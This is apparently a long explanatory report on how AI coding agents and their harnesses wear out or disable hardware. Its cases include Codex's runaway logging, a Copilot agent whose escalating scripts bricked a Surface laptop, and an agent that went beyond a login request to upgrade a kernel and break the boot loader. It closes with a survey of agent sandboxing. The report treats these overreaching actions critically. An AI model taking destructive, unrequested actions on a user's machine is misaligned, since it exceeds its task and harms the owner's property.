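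On the day OpenAI closed the issue, another user reported that the Windows desktop version still had the fault. Two days later, someone reported that a MacBook Air was writing about 207 MB a minute while Codex was almost idle. A folder of temporary copies related to Apple's software signatures had also grown to 12 GB on that machine, so the diagnostic log may not have been the only cause of the writes.

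Version 0.143.0, released since then, stops Codex from saving one class of log entries, which is probably the third repair. It also removes the full text of some network messages from the trace and turns on remote plugins, add-ons that Codex fetches over the internet, for everybody by default. Aident AI's *Codex Writing Gigabytes a Day?* connects remote plugins with a separate fault, in which Codex rewrites its saved catalogue of plugins every few seconds. One machine with that fault wrote about 65 GB a day. Aident AI sells tools for agents, and the figure again comes from a single computer, but the new default may have exposed more people to the fault.

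Complaints continued into July. A Reddit post about Macs that slowed down while Codex was running, and stayed slow after it closed, received more than 400 votes. When the user asked Codex for the cause, it cited its own excessive disk activity and graphics load. IT之家 suggested that the slowdown might instead come from a fault in which Codex repeatedly triggers the macOS component that checks whether programs are safe to open. That component can stay very active after Codex closes, which fits the complaint better than disk activity does.

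By 20 July 2026, OpenAI had fixed most of the original logging fault. Users were still reporting heavy writes from Codex, but at least some of these had other causes.

### How long a drive would last

Fan's 37 TB over 21 days is about 1.76 TB a day, or 643 TB a year. At that rate, a drive rated for 600 TB would reach its rating in about 340 days. If the repair reduced the total by 85%, the computer would write about 96 TB a year, and the drive would reach its rating in a little over six years.

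Several assumptions in that calculation make the result worse than most people should expect. Fan's computer ran Codex around the clock. Someone running it eight hours a day at the same rate would write about 214 TB a year and reach the drive's rating in just under three years. After the repair, the same person would write about 32 TB a year and take almost 19 years to reach it. The 37 TB also includes writes from other sources, although Codex was the largest steady one. The 85% reduction applies only to the logs, so total writing on Fan's computer would have fallen by somewhat less.

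Write amplification, the extra copying inside the drive, makes the result slightly too optimistic. The standard counter on drives of this kind records what the computer sends, so the 37 TB includes the database's double writing but not this copying. Manufacturers allow for some internal copying when they set a rating, but a constant stream of tiny changes can cause more than they assumed.

Other users' figures are much lower than Fan's. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex桌面端被曝月消耗150GB流量和5TB硬盘写入量* (2026) describes a Mac on which 4.8 TB were written to the drive in a month of normal development work, with Codex left open in the background. The table projects each measurement over a full year and compares it with a 600 TB rating.

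| Measurement | Writes in a year at that rate | Time to reach 600 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Fan's computer before the repair, 37 TB in 21 days | 643 TB | 340 days |
| The same computer with an 85% reduction (calculated) | 96 TB | 6 years |
| MacBook Air, 207 MB a minute (IT之家) | 109 TB | 5.5 years |
| Mac with Codex in the background, 4.8 TB in a month (虎嗅网) | 58 TB | 10 years |
| Plugin catalogue fault, 65 GB a day (Aident AI) | 24 TB | 25 years |

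These are all single machines whose owners had a reason to check, so a typical user's machine probably wrote less. Kocpc also notes that some people only ask an agent for a small program now and then, while others leave one running all day. The 600 TB rating is only a reference point, because ratings usually rise with capacity. A 256 GB drive of similar quality might be rated for about 150 TB, which it would reach in less than a year and a half at the MacBook Air's rate. In many recent laptops the storage chips are soldered to the motherboard, so the owner can't just replace a worn-out drive.

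As of 23 June, nobody had publicly documented a drive failure caused by the logging, according to *OpenAI Codex silently writes 640 TB a year to users' SSDs*. Antipov also found no confirmed failures. This is reassuring about the damage so far, but it is little evidence of how dangerous the fault would have been if it had continued. Even a computer that wrote at Fan's rate from the beginning of March until the first repair would have written about 200 TB, a third of a 600 TB rating, which a new drive should easily survive. The effect will show up years later, if at all, when a drive that has also been used for other work fails somewhat early and nobody is likely to connect the failure with a log from 2026.

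### The cost estimate

The Register reported in its headline that the needless writing was "costing millions". According to Antipov, such figures came from a discussion in which one developer calculated that a 2 TB drive had lost about $38.64 worth of its endurance. Someone else then estimated that the fault had used up several million dollars' worth across all users between March and June. Both estimates put a price on each terabyte written and don't represent repair bills or compensation that anyone paid.

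Pricing endurance this way makes sense for a data centre that runs its drives until they wear out. Most people replace a laptop while its drive still has plenty of endurance left, so they lose nothing if Codex uses some of the surplus. An owner whose soldered storage wears out could lose much more than the price of a drive, since the repair may involve a new motherboard. The total also depends on how many people left Codex running and for how long, which the public figures don't show. "Millions" is therefore a rough estimate of value used up, and owners could eventually pay far less.

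### Writes that no permission would have stopped

Codex did not need an administrator password to write the 37 TB. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex keeps its logs and caches in a folder inside the user's home directory, where any program the user starts can normally save files. Blocking Codex from this folder would also have cut it off from its settings and, for some users, its saved login.

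The harness, not the model, wrote the logs, and it kept writing them while the agent was waiting for work. OpenAI describes Codex's sandbox as limiting the commands that the model generates, so the sandbox would not have restricted the logging. Codex also did not ask the user to approve the logging.

The harness's tendency to stay open made a difference. 虎嗅网 contrasts the Codex desktop app, which keeps working in the background, with Anthropic's Claude Code, which runs in a terminal and has no permanent background process. *OpenAI Codex silently writes 640 TB a year to users' SSDs* likewise describes Claude Code's users as largely unaffected. But a background process is not harmful in itself, and a program that starts only when needed could still write far too much while it runs. Fan's figures came from the command-line version of Codex, which was left open all day.

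macOS can record a warning when a program writes an unusual amount of data, but few owners open the diagnostic records that hold these warnings. Classmethod's *Do AI Coding CLI Tools Destroy SSDs?* (2026) used the warnings, among other checks, to examine Claude Code and Claude Desktop for similar problems. The drive's own counter shows the total amount written but not which program wrote it, so Fan had to trace the writes to Codex separately.

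### Worn memory in cars and phones

Tesla's cars had a similar problem on a much larger scale, and it caused actual failures. In January 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked the company to recall about 158,000 Model S and Model X cars because a memory chip behind the central touchscreen was wearing out. Tesla recalled about 135,000 the following month. According to NHTSA, the 8 GB chip had a life of 3,000 write-and-erase cycles, which the cars would use up in five or six years. When the chip failed, the driver could lose the rear-view camera picture, the controls for clearing the windscreen and some warning sounds.

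The cars' software saved data during normal driving, and independent repairers blamed much of the wear on excessive logging. Tesla did not accept that a part with a limited life was defective, but it agreed to the recall and offered a larger chip. NHTSA's view seems better for a car, which people expect to drive for much longer than six years.

Such modest use could wear out the chip because it was small. An 8 GB chip that tolerates 3,000 cycles can absorb about 24 TB of writes, or roughly 11 GB a day for six years. Fan's computer wrote more than 24 TB in two weeks. A 1 TB drive could withstand this because it had over a hundred times as many cells to spread the writes across. A coding agent running on a small device with a few gigabytes of flash could do serious damage with far less logging than Codex produced.

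In 2017 Tao Zhang and three colleagues showed that a simple app with no special permissions could wear out a phone's storage in days or weeks, just by writing to files it was allowed to use. They presented the work as *Flash Drive Lifespan is a Problem* at HotOS, a workshop for operating systems researchers. Many engineers had considered flash wear a solved problem, because drives in larger computers usually outlast the machines around them.

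Zhang's team deliberately wrote as much data as they could, so their results show how quickly an app could destroy a phone, not how often this happens. Codex's excessive writing was accidental. An app needs the phone owner's permission to use the camera or read the contacts, but on phones and desktop computers it can write any number of gigabytes a day without permission. A write budget, or daily limit for each program, would have given Codex's users a reason to look at the logging in February, when the file on their disks still seemed an ordinary size.

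## The Surface laptop disabled by a Copilot script

In the Copilot incident, the model itself wrote the harmful commands, and a few scripts were enough to disable a laptop. Codex wore drives down more slowly, through logging that no model had initiated.

The Register reported the incident on 12 June 2026. Jack Darcy, a security researcher in Australia, had asked Copilot to adjust the screen backlight on a Surface. In a statement that Slashdot reproduces, Darcy said Copilot "autonomously created and executed" four scripts, each more aggressive than the last. They searched for the backlight setting by sending raw requests to the embedded controller, the chip that also manages the battery and fans. The laptop kept running but did not start again after a reboot.

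The public accounts don't establish which Copilot product Darcy was using. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub use the name for several products, including the assistant in Windows and a coding agent. The operating system is also uncertain. A Slashdot reader guessed that it was Linux, and the technical terms in Darcy's statement fit Linux better than Windows. If the laptop was running Linux, Darcy was probably using a coding agent rather than the Windows assistant.

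It is also unclear whether Darcy approved each script or had let Copilot run whatever it wrote. The word "autonomously" suggests the latter. An approval prompt might not have helped much, because the flaw was not public at the time and even someone who read the scripts carefully could have approved them.

### Searching by trial and error

Coding agents often solve problems by trying something, reading the error and trying again. This works well with software because most wrong guesses only produce an error message, but a wrong guess sent to a controller may be a valid request for something else.

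The Surface controller made such accidents more likely because it mixed requests that read a value with requests that changed one. A program looking for the backlight setting could therefore change other settings on the way. Designers can avoid this by separating the two kinds of request, or by having the device reject changes until somebody unlocks it. The Surface controller accepted changes without anyone having to press a button or move a jumper. A physical switch like the one Sophos analysts added to their test machines could have blocked the scripts regardless of what Copilot sent.

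According to Slashdot's headline, a "single packet" could brick the laptops. The packet is a message sent inside the computer, not across a network. It reminded one reader of the "ping of death", a malformed network message that could crash Windows machines around 2000. That attack worked remotely, whereas the Surface fault needs a program already running on the laptop. But if one message is enough, limiting how many requests an agent may send offers little protection, because its first guess could be the harmful one.

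Another reader mentioned the "killer poke", a command for the Commodore PET home computer of the late 1970s. It sped up the display on early models but could damage the monitor on later ones, which had different display circuits. An agent runs a similar risk when it finds advice about one laptop's controller and tries it on another model.

Copilot was checking for a change in brightness, so it probably could not tell a script that did nothing from one that damaged something else, and either result would have led it to try harder. The monitor driver included with Windows, by contrast, never sets brightness levels by guesswork.

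Several Slashdot readers were more interested in Copilot's behaviour than in the flaw. One thought that an assistant unable to change the brightness should have said so and explained how the user could do it. Another asked Google's Gemini how to adjust the brightness of a Surface, and it named the standard Windows controls. Gemini's answer suggests that the normal method was easy to find, at least if Darcy's laptop was running Windows. It isn't a fair comparison of the two models, since Gemini was answering a question and had no laptop to operate.

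A third reader described Codex being just as persistent. The user had asked why a button in an Android app was cut off at the edge of a window. When the user came back, Codex had downloaded four versions of the Android development kit and was 12 GB into copying Android's source code. The reader may have exaggerated, but even if the story is accurate, the user lost only some time, disk space and a tiny part of the drive's write endurance. Copilot also started from a small request, but its failed attempts affected a chip that the owner couldn't restore by simply reinstalling software.

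### No sign of damage before the restart

A computer reads much of its startup firmware, and many of the related settings, only when it starts. After that it works largely from copies in ordinary memory, so a program can ruin the stored version with no immediate effect. This is probably why Darcy's laptop kept working until the reboot. The Samsung and MSI laptops also failed only when they next tried to start. Official updates usually take effect after a restart too. According to Microsoft's *Surface Laptop 5 update history*, owners have to restart the laptop to complete an installation.

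An agent that checked its own work would have found nothing wrong with the laptop. It could have confirmed that the scripts had run and that the computer still responded, but these checks would not have shown whether it would start again. A benchmark such as VeriHarm-Bench, which tests separately for damage after the agent has finished, would miss this kind of fault unless it restarted the machine.

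Restarting the laptop as a test would have revealed the damage without preventing it, and an agent running on the laptop couldn't have reported the result because the laptop no longer started. Restarting after each script would at least have narrowed down which of the four caused it. Checking afterwards is therefore a poor substitute for knowing beforehand what a request does when an agent works directly on hardware.

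The delay also makes the cause easy to miss. When the first Samsung laptop failed, tadazmas thought it had nothing to do with Linux. Darcy, a security researcher, was well placed to connect the scripts with the failure. Someone who asked for a dimmer screen on Monday and restarted the laptop on Friday would probably report a faulty laptop. PC Perspective's *The Attack Surface On Microsoft Surface Shrinks* reports that The Register had heard of similar failures before but could not confirm that this flaw had caused them. Darcy's is the only public case in which an agent triggered the fault, but there may have been others that nobody recognised.

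### A dead motherboard or a boot loop

Darcy said the laptop was permanently bricked and needed a new motherboard. Microsoft described a milder problem, saying that an outdated interface in the startup firmware "could trigger a boot loop on some devices", meaning that the computer restarts repeatedly without finishing startup.

Accounts also differ on what the scripts damaged. Slashdot's summary says the scripts overwrote the embedded controller's firmware. PC Perspective wrote that an unpatched Surface could overwrite its UEFI and Secure Boot firmware, which would stop it from passing its power-on checks. Microsoft's statement mentions UEFI but doesn't say that anything was overwritten.

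Darcy and Microsoft could both be right about the outcome, because a laptop in a boot loop may or may not be repairable. The server in Chen and Oswald's voltage experiments recovered from an endless loop, but the corrupted controllers at the Polish wind and solar farms did not. Microsoft didn't explain in its statement how an owner could end the loop on a Surface. If the owner can't, the laptop is a hard brick regardless of what its screen shows.

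Microsoft can examine its firmware and test many devices, so it is in a better position than Darcy to explain the fault. It also has a reason to make the fault sound minor. Darcy's evidence comes from one laptop, and the need for a new motherboard doesn't prove that the old one was beyond repair. A workshop might have been able to restore the chip's contents, as some did after CIH. This makes little difference to an ordinary owner. The processor and memory in a thin laptop are usually soldered to the motherboard, so replacing it can cost a large part of the laptop's price.

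### "No realistic attack scenario"

Microsoft replied that there was "no realistic attack scenario", reasoning that an attack would require administrator privileges and a device with Secure Boot turned off. WireByte's *Microsoft Surfaces Bricking Flaw Mostly Patched After Copilot Bug Discovery* (2026) also reported that the company considered the risk low.

This answer is fairly convincing about attackers, because they rarely gain anything by destroying a laptop. PC Perspective also thought the failure was "unlikely to ever occur in the wild", though it added that the damage could be significant.

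The failure had already happened without an attacker, to somebody who wanted to change the brightness of a screen. Needing administrator rights and a laptop with Secure Boot off is an obstacle for an outsider. An owner who has set up a laptop this way has already met both conditions, and so has any agent the owner runs as administrator. Microsoft's reply is therefore little help in judging how likely an accident is, which depends on how often programs with these privileges send the controller requests with unknown effects.

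The number of exposed laptops is probably small. The Register reported that laptops managed by an employer were not at risk, but that the flaw might affect people who use Linux or custom Windows drivers, have turned off the protections for a game, or allow the laptop to start from a USB stick. A Slashdot reader asked who would disable the protections apart from a handful of developers trying to run Linux and security researchers trying to break things. But developers and security researchers are also some of the people most likely to give a coding agent administrator rights.

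Microsoft is also preparing to have Copilot repair computers. Allan (2026), in *Hey Copilot, Outlook.com isn't working. Can you fix that?*, reported in November that the company had shown Copilot troubleshooting a Windows 11 PC. The feature will work only on Copilot+ PCs, which are newer Windows machines with a chip for running AI models. These normally come with Secure Boot turned on, so they would not usually meet the conditions for the Surface fault. But people expect a troubleshooter to keep going when its first repair fails, as Copilot did on Darcy's laptop.

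PC Perspective wrote that the affected laptops depended entirely on Secure Boot to stop the controller from writing where it shouldn't. This was weak protection, because someone who turns Secure Boot off to install Linux has no reason to expect that a request about the backlight could disable the laptop. Under Chen and Oswald's principle that root should not be able to damage the hardware, the controller itself would perform the check. Giving Copilot's scripts permission to change only the brightness would also have kept them away from the other settings.

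### Vague notes for the updates

Microsoft had been "quietly patching" the flaw for 90 days when The Register published its story, according to Slashdot, which puts the start in mid-March 2026. The 90 days may have started with the report to Microsoft rather than the first update, because that is a common period in coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher withholds details while the company prepares a fix.

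Microsoft's public update notes don't mention the flaw, but some are consistent with a fix for it. On 28 April the company released new controller firmware for the Surface Laptop 5, saying only that it "reduces potential system vulnerabilities to help protect against malicious threats". The same sentence appears with controller updates in Microsoft's *Surface Laptop 6 for Business update history*, on 6 May, and *Surface Laptop 4 update history*, on 27 May, for the versions with Intel processors. The 28 April and 6 May releases contained only controller firmware. If they fixed the flaw, at least part of it was in the controller, as Darcy said, although Microsoft's statement mentioned only UEFI.

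The notes also leave it unclear whether one update was enough. The Laptop 4 release included a second security fix, for a vulnerability that could let a program gain more privileges than it should have. On 22 June, ten days after the news came out, the Laptop 6 received a controller update with a fix described in the same words. That fix may have addressed a separate problem or completed the same repair.

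Keeping quiet before 12 June was reasonable, since a detailed note could have shown people how to disable laptops that didn't yet have the update, but it is harder to justify after that date. Microsoft sometimes gives more detail, and its August notes for all three laptops identify two other vulnerabilities by their public reference numbers. Owners can't find out from the spring notes whether a laptop is safe to use with an agent. The phrase "malicious threats" may also mislead owners who aren't worried about attackers into thinking the update can wait.

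Microsoft had repaired a weakness in the same chip before. In October 2024 it strengthened an authentication feature on the Laptop 5, which checks who or what is making a request, to fix what it called a "significant security vulnerability" in the controller. Nothing in the notes links this repair to the flaw that Copilot found. But the Laptop 5 is on the list of devices said to be affected in 2026, so the earlier repair either addressed a different problem or did not go far enough.

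### The devices said to be affected

The Register was uncertain which devices had the flaw. Its source believed the flaw affected the Surface Laptop 3 to 6 and all three generations of the Surface Book, but not the Surface Go. Nobody had tested the versions with ARM processors. Microsoft said only that "some devices" were affected and that it had released updates for most of them.

Age may explain some of the exceptions. Microsoft's *Surface driver and firmware lifecycle* sets a date for each device after which the company stops publishing firmware. Four of the seven models on the source's list had passed that date before Microsoft began repairing the flaw. Firmware support for the three generations of the Surface Book ended between November 2021 and April 2025, and support for the Laptop 3 ended in July 2024. Microsoft could have issued firmware for them anyway, but its statement doesn't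 say that it did. Their owners can still keep Secure Boot on, which Microsoft says prevents the fault.

Even on a supported laptop, the repair may not reach the people who need it most. Microsoft delivers these updates in stages through Windows Update, and the spring releases require a fairly recent version of Windows 11. People who have replaced Windows with Linux won't get them that way, and they are among the most likely to have turned Secure Boot off.

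### The planned redesign

David Abzarian, the chief architect for Surface, said that Microsoft was also making a longer-term change by writing Surface controller firmware from scratch in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent many common memory errors. Microsoft calls this project Secure EC. In a second project, called Project Patina, it is rewriting a central part of the startup firmware in Rust. Some Surface drivers are in Rust too, and Microsoft is helping to develop a framework for other companies to write Windows drivers in it. Abzarian said that all of this work was open source, so outsiders will be able to examine how the new controller firmware handles requests.

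The flaw in the Surface seems to have been mostly a design mistake. The controller mixed requests that could change important settings with harmless ones and required no physical unlocking step. Rust can stop a badly formed message from making the firmware write outside its allotted memory, but new firmware could repeat the same design without any memory errors.

Starting from scratch gives Microsoft a chance to separate reading from writing and to have the controller reject dangerous changes. Abzarian's statement mentions better reliability and security but neither of these measures. It also describes the new design as a feature of the latest Surface for Business hardware, so owners of the affected laptops will probably have to rely on the updates to their existing firmware.

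## Boot, driver and firmware changes made with AI agents

According to Darcy, the Surface needed a new motherboard. AI agents have also stopped computers from starting in cases where the owners could undo the damage. How hard this was depended mostly on where the changed data was stored. A computer with a broken operating system on its drive can still start from a memory stick. If its startup firmware is broken, it usually can't start at all, and somebody has to access the firmware chip with another device.

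### An upgrade that nobody requested

In September 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked an agent to log in to a desktop computer on his home network. He had forgotten its network address and wanted the agent to find it. The agent was a simple program that ran the commands Anthropic's model Claude wrote and showed Claude the results.

*AI #84*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces Shlegeris's account. Shlegeris walked away and forgot that the agent was running. When he came back to his laptop ten minutes later, the agent had found the desktop, logged in, looked over the system and begun to upgrade the software, including the kernel. The agent then investigated why the upgrade was slow. When the upgrade finished, the desktop still wasn't using the new kernel. Shlegeris was by then "amused enough to just let it continue", and the agent edited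 the boot loader's settings, after which the desktop no longer started.

A Linux computer normally keeps running its old kernel until it restarts, so there may have been nothing to fix.

Nothing in the account suggests that any hardware was harmed. The agent changed programs and settings on the drive, and the startup firmware presumably still worked but could not find a working operating system. Booting from a USB stick and correcting the boot settings would probably have repaired the desktop, and reinstalling Linux almost certainly would have. The failure was therefore a soft brick, and a very mild one, since a computer with an empty drive fails to start in much the same way. Shlegeris's posts don't mention a repair.

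Shlegeris asked the agent only for a login, according to the post quoted in Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot*. The article itself says that Shlegeris had asked for some software updates and changes to security settings, and that the agent then went too far. This version implies that the agent botched a job its user wanted done, but the agent had finished the requested login before it changed anything.

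An agent can find a computer and log in to it without administrator privileges, but upgrading a kernel requires them, so the agent must have been able to get them through the account on the desktop.

thezvi thought that Shlegeris had more or less asked for the trouble, but also that agents pressed on like this by default and were "quite bad at it" at the time. They have become much better at it since. A current agent might well have completed the upgrade and left a working desktop, in which case Shlegeris would have come back to a new kernel that he hadn't requested and might not have noticed. Greater skill makes a failed start less likely, but it doesn't keep an agent within its task.

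Shlegeris could publish the agent's logs because the harness ran on his laptop and only the desktop had failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites the case to show how much an agent's tools matter when something goes wrong, and recommends that developers and deployers keep information that investigators may later request. If an agent disables the machine that holds its logs, investigators may have to recover the drive before they can find out what happened.

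A harness can cause the same kind of failure without any decision by the model. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Code in 2025, a bug in its automatic updater made some computers unstable, according to Techzine's *Bug in Claude Code led to faltering hardware*. It affected users who had installed the program as root, which let the updater alter normally restricted folders. Some had to set up a rescue instance, a separate working system, to repair the damaged one. The article describes problems with files and permissions but no broken parts, despite its headline. Anthropic removed the bug and published a troubleshooting guide.

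In May 2026 a user reported that Claude Code had updated a computer's graphics drivers while diagnosing a power problem. This is a single unconfirmed account, and updating a driver is a fairly normal thing to try in that situation. Drivers are stored on the drive, so an owner can usually go back to an earlier version, if necessary by starting the computer with a basic display driver. But a graphics driver also helps manage the card's speed, fans and power, so a bad one can affect the hardware more than most programs can.

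### Claude's changes to an old computer's firmware

In August 2026, Doug Brown, a hardware enthusiast, asked Claude to change the firmware on a motherboard from an eMachines EL1200, a cheap 2008 computer that officially supported 4 GB of memory. Brown had installed 8 GB. Linux ran normally, but the computer froze whenever he tried to open the firmware's setup menu. He had given up on the problem in 2021 after trying several official updates and a modification of his own.

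This time he gave Claude a copy of the firmware and described the fault. About half an hour later, Claude returned an explanation and a modified version. The setup menu shows the size of each memory module, so the firmware has to turn a number into text. It repeatedly divides the number by ten, and each remainder gives one digit. The firmware allowed eight bits for the result of each division, enough for values up to 255. The first division gives 204 for a 2 GB module (2,048 megabytes), which fits, but 409 for a 4 GB module (4,096 megabytes), which doesn't, so the processor reports an error and the menu freezes.

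Claude also pointed out that a single 4 GB module should cause the freeze, even though the total would be within the official limit. Brown tried it, and the freeze occurred.

Brown wrote the modified firmware to the chip himself. The program he used then read the chip back and confirmed that it matched the file, but this check did not test whether the firmware worked. When he restarted the computer, the fan turned but nothing appeared on the screen.

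Claude took six minutes to find its mistake after Brown described the result. The firmware stores many of its parts compressed, but Claude had put the corrected part back uncompressed. The extra space it took up shifted later parts, including some that had to be at fixed locations. Claude then wrote its own compression program to make the corrected part fit without moving anything else.

Brown knew a second failure would mean another laborious repair, so he asked for more testing before he tried again. Claude built a simple simulation of the processor to run the corrected code, and checked that the firmware's own software could unpack the new part. These tests couldn't show that the whole computer would start. When Brown tried again, the computer started, and the menu opened and listed 8 GB.

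Brown thought the investigation would have taken him weeks. It succeeded, though on one machine, and the more careful testing came only after the failure, at Brown's request.

Claude worked by trial and error, as Copilot did on Darcy's laptop, but it worked on a file, and Brown decided when to put the result on the hardware. His involvement didn't prevent the first failure, because he had turned to Claude partly to avoid hours of reading machine code and so couldn't spot a misplaced part. He could, however, make sure he had a way to recover if a change failed.

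The board accepted whatever he wrote to it. A signature check would have blocked both the version that disabled the computer and the one that repaired it.

### Recovery equipment

Brown got the computer working again with an external programmer, a small device that connects a second computer directly to the firmware chip. A Framework laptop owner explains in *PSA*, a discussion on the company's forum, that this device, which owners call a flasher, can write to the chip even when the laptop won't start. It also requires a suitable firmware file, and Brown had a copy he had made before the experiment.

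The repair still required soldering. People can often clip a programmer to a chip while it is on the board, but Brown's programmer couldn't detect the chip, apparently because the rest of the board was drawing the power meant for it. He had to separate the chip's power connection from the board with a soldering iron. He then restored the original firmware and checked that the computer started before installing Claude's second version, so that the earlier fault could not be the cause of any new failure.

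This was a hard brick because the repair needed special equipment, but Brown didn't replace any parts, and basic hardware programmers cost only a few dollars. He had the necessary skill and had prepared for a failure, and the motherboard had cost him almost nothing.

No agent could have done this repair alone, because somebody had to open the case. Claude could still help with the next attempt, because Brown's conversation with it did not depend on the failed computer.

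### An official update that disabled laptops

An owner can need the same equipment after installing an update exactly as the manufacturer recommends. Framework sells laptops designed for easy repair. On 6 July 2026, it released version 3.20 of the startup firmware, or BIOS, for its Laptop 13 with AMD Ryzen 7040 processors (Framework, 2026). According to Framework, the update supports the touchpad and speakers of a newer model, the Laptop 13 Pro, and fixes several faults, such as a failure to start from certain encrypted drives. It also included security fixes, so owners had a good reason to install it.

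By 19 August, several users had reported that the BIOS update bricked their laptops, according to Ars Technica's *Framework responds to complaints that BIOS update bricks Ryzen 7040 laptops* (2026). One owner in Canada had waited four weeks before installing it, in case Framework withdrew or replaced it. The laptop froze with a corrupted image on its screen and did not start again. Framework's support staff suggested letting the battery run down, but that didn't help, and they concluded that the laptop needed a new motherboard. This would cost the owner at least 500 Canadian dollars because the one-year warranty had ended.

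The owner instead spent about 20 US dollars on tools, including a programmer and a probe with spring-loaded pins that needed no soldering. Framework had not supplied a suitable firmware file, so the owner extracted one from the company's update package. Writing it to the chip took less than a minute, with the probe held in place by hand. Afterwards the laptop showed a placeholder instead of its serial number and had lost the list of systems it could start, apparently because the chip had stored both.

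In the forum discussion *BIOS update stuck*, one owner described a successful repair with a chip programmer, and another replied that the vast majority of people couldn't do the same. One member considered buying the tools to repair other people's laptops. A user in *PSA* had ordered a programmer before installing the update, in case it failed.

Some manufacturers build in an easier way to recover firmware. A desktop motherboard that ASUS sold in 2004 could reload its firmware from a floppy disk or CD after a failed update, and some Dell and HP laptops can restore theirs from a backup. The owner in Canada found no equivalent on the Framework laptop.

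In *Framework Laptop 13 Ryzen 7040 BIOS 3.20 Release STABLE*, the thread under Framework's announcement, one user wanted the company to withdraw the update immediately and go back to version 3.18. The user also argued that Framework should replace the boards even after the warranty ends, because a company that provides updates for its own hardware leads people to expect them to work. Framework later agreed to replace boards it confirmed were affected, in or out of warranty.

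These reports don't show how often the update fails, because people whose update worked had little reason to post. The fault may also lie partly in the way the laptop installs updates, not only in the contents of version 3.20. *Success in recovering from bad BIOS upgrade* describes a much earlier update on the same model that froze after about ten minutes with a similarly garbled screen, and mentions other reports like it.

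No AI agent was involved in the Canadian owner's case, but an agent told to keep that laptop up to date would have had good grounds to do the same. The update was genuine, so it would have passed a signature check. An agent might have found the warnings if it had searched the forum first, but Framework's download page alone would have shown it only that version 3.20 was listed as stable and as the latest release.

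### Which accounts can install firmware on Linux

The Canadian owner installed the update with fwupd, the program that most Linux distributions use to update firmware. It downloads firmware from a service where manufacturers publish their updates and checks its signature. By default, someone using an ordinary account has to supply an administrator's password to update the computer's own startup firmware.

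The person doesn't have to be logged in as root, because a background service does the privileged work. On some distributions, a member of the administrators' group who is logged in at the machine can install signed firmware without typing a password. An agent started from that person's terminal could then request a firmware update without a prompt, unless its harness required approval. As with the Surface, a failure would appear only after the restart, when the agent was no longer running.

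Ordinary software upgrades, like the one on Shlegeris's desktop, use a different program and don't normally change the startup firmware. But a user who tells an agent to update everything on a laptop may be thinking of the browser, while the agent could reasonably include the firmware. An agent running in an ordinary account without the administrator's password could still check whether an update was available and let the user decide when to install it.

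## How coding and computer-use agents are confined today

By default, a coding agent started from a terminal can do everything the developer's own account can do. Wiesen calls this "powerful and potentially dangerous" in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft therefore add their own limits. A sandbox can use the operating system to restrict what the agent's commands do, or the harness can hold a command until a person or a second AI model approves it.

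Unlike approval, a boundary works even if nobody realises that a command is dangerous. In the backlight incident, even a careful reviewer might not have recognised the danger.

### File and network rules

Codex runs the model's commands in a sandbox by default. According to a June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, they can read files almost anywhere but can write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and they have no network access. Any program a command starts inherits the same limits, and Codex asks the user before going beyond them.

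OpenAI recommends this mode for folders under version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, and a read-only mode for other folders. Version control is a good reason to trust an agent with files, because the user can undo its mistakes. A laptop's firmware has no earlier copy to restore unless the owner has saved one and can write it back, as Doug Brown did with the old eMachines board.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar sandbox, but it is off by default, and on Windows it runs only inside a Linux environment. Anthropic says the sandbox covers the commands Claude runs in a terminal and the processes they start. Claude's built-in file-editing tools follow separate permission rules, and some add-ons run with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code normally runs the commands without it. An organisation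 can change this setting so that Claude Code doesn't start without the sandbox.

These rules give hardware some protection on Linux, though neither company designed them for that purpose. The files through which Linux presents devices and UEFI variables lie outside the project folder, so a sandboxed clean-up command that accidentally targeted the firmware settings should fail. Programs on macOS and Windows reach much of the hardware through other interfaces, so an owner can learn less from file rules about what an agent can do to the machine. Anthropic also advises care over which system services a sandboxed command may contact, since some act with more privileges than the command.

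Anthropic says that during computer use, when Claude opens programs and controls the screen, it works on the user's actual desktop and not in an isolated environment. The user approves each application separately. That approval presumably covers everything in the application's window, so a user who lets Claude read a temperature in a motherboard maker's tuning program may also have let it move the voltage slider.

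### Separate accounts on Windows

In September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or give Codex full access.

Wiesen's team considered three protections that Windows already had. One was designed for apps whose exact needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may use any program on the computer. Another would have marked the project folder as less trusted, which would have let other untrusted programs write there. The third, Windows Sandbox, is a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. It offered much stronger isolation, but Codex had to work with the user's own files and tools, and the Home edition of Windows doesn't include it.

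OpenAI's first design for confining Codex on Windows restricted where commands could write but could only discourage network use. The current design runs commands under separate local accounts that Codex creates, which OpenAI's *Windows* describes as having lower privileges. The Windows firewall blocks one of these accounts from the internet. An administrator has to approve the setup. If that isn't possible, Codex falls back on the earlier, weaker design, according to *Windows*.

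The restricted account is probably the most useful part of this design for protecting hardware. A developer's own account may be able to install drivers or change firmware settings, but a command running under a restricted account can't use those rights. OpenAI created the accounts because a firewall rule needs an account to target, so the hardware protection seems to be a by-product.

Microsoft is building separate accounts for agents into Windows. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) says that Copilot Actions, a feature that operates programs for the user, runs under an agent account so that Windows can tell the agent's actions from the user's. The agent works in its own session with its own desktop. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025, last updated in December) describes this as a preview that is off by default and that only an administrator can turn on. The agent can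 request access to six of the user's folders, including Documents and Downloads, and can use any program installed for all users of the computer.

Microsoft also commits to least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. An agent must never have more rights than the person who started it. As worded, this doesn't rule out administrator rights for an administrator's agent, though Microsoft planned stricter rules for agent accounts in later releases.

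Microsoft listed among the preview's known issues that Windows would not go to sleep while Copilot had an active conversation. A laptop that its owner believes is asleep could therefore stay awake in a bag, draining its battery and warming up. An idle agent need not produce much heat, though, because its session uses the processor less when it is less active.

### Approval prompts and automated review

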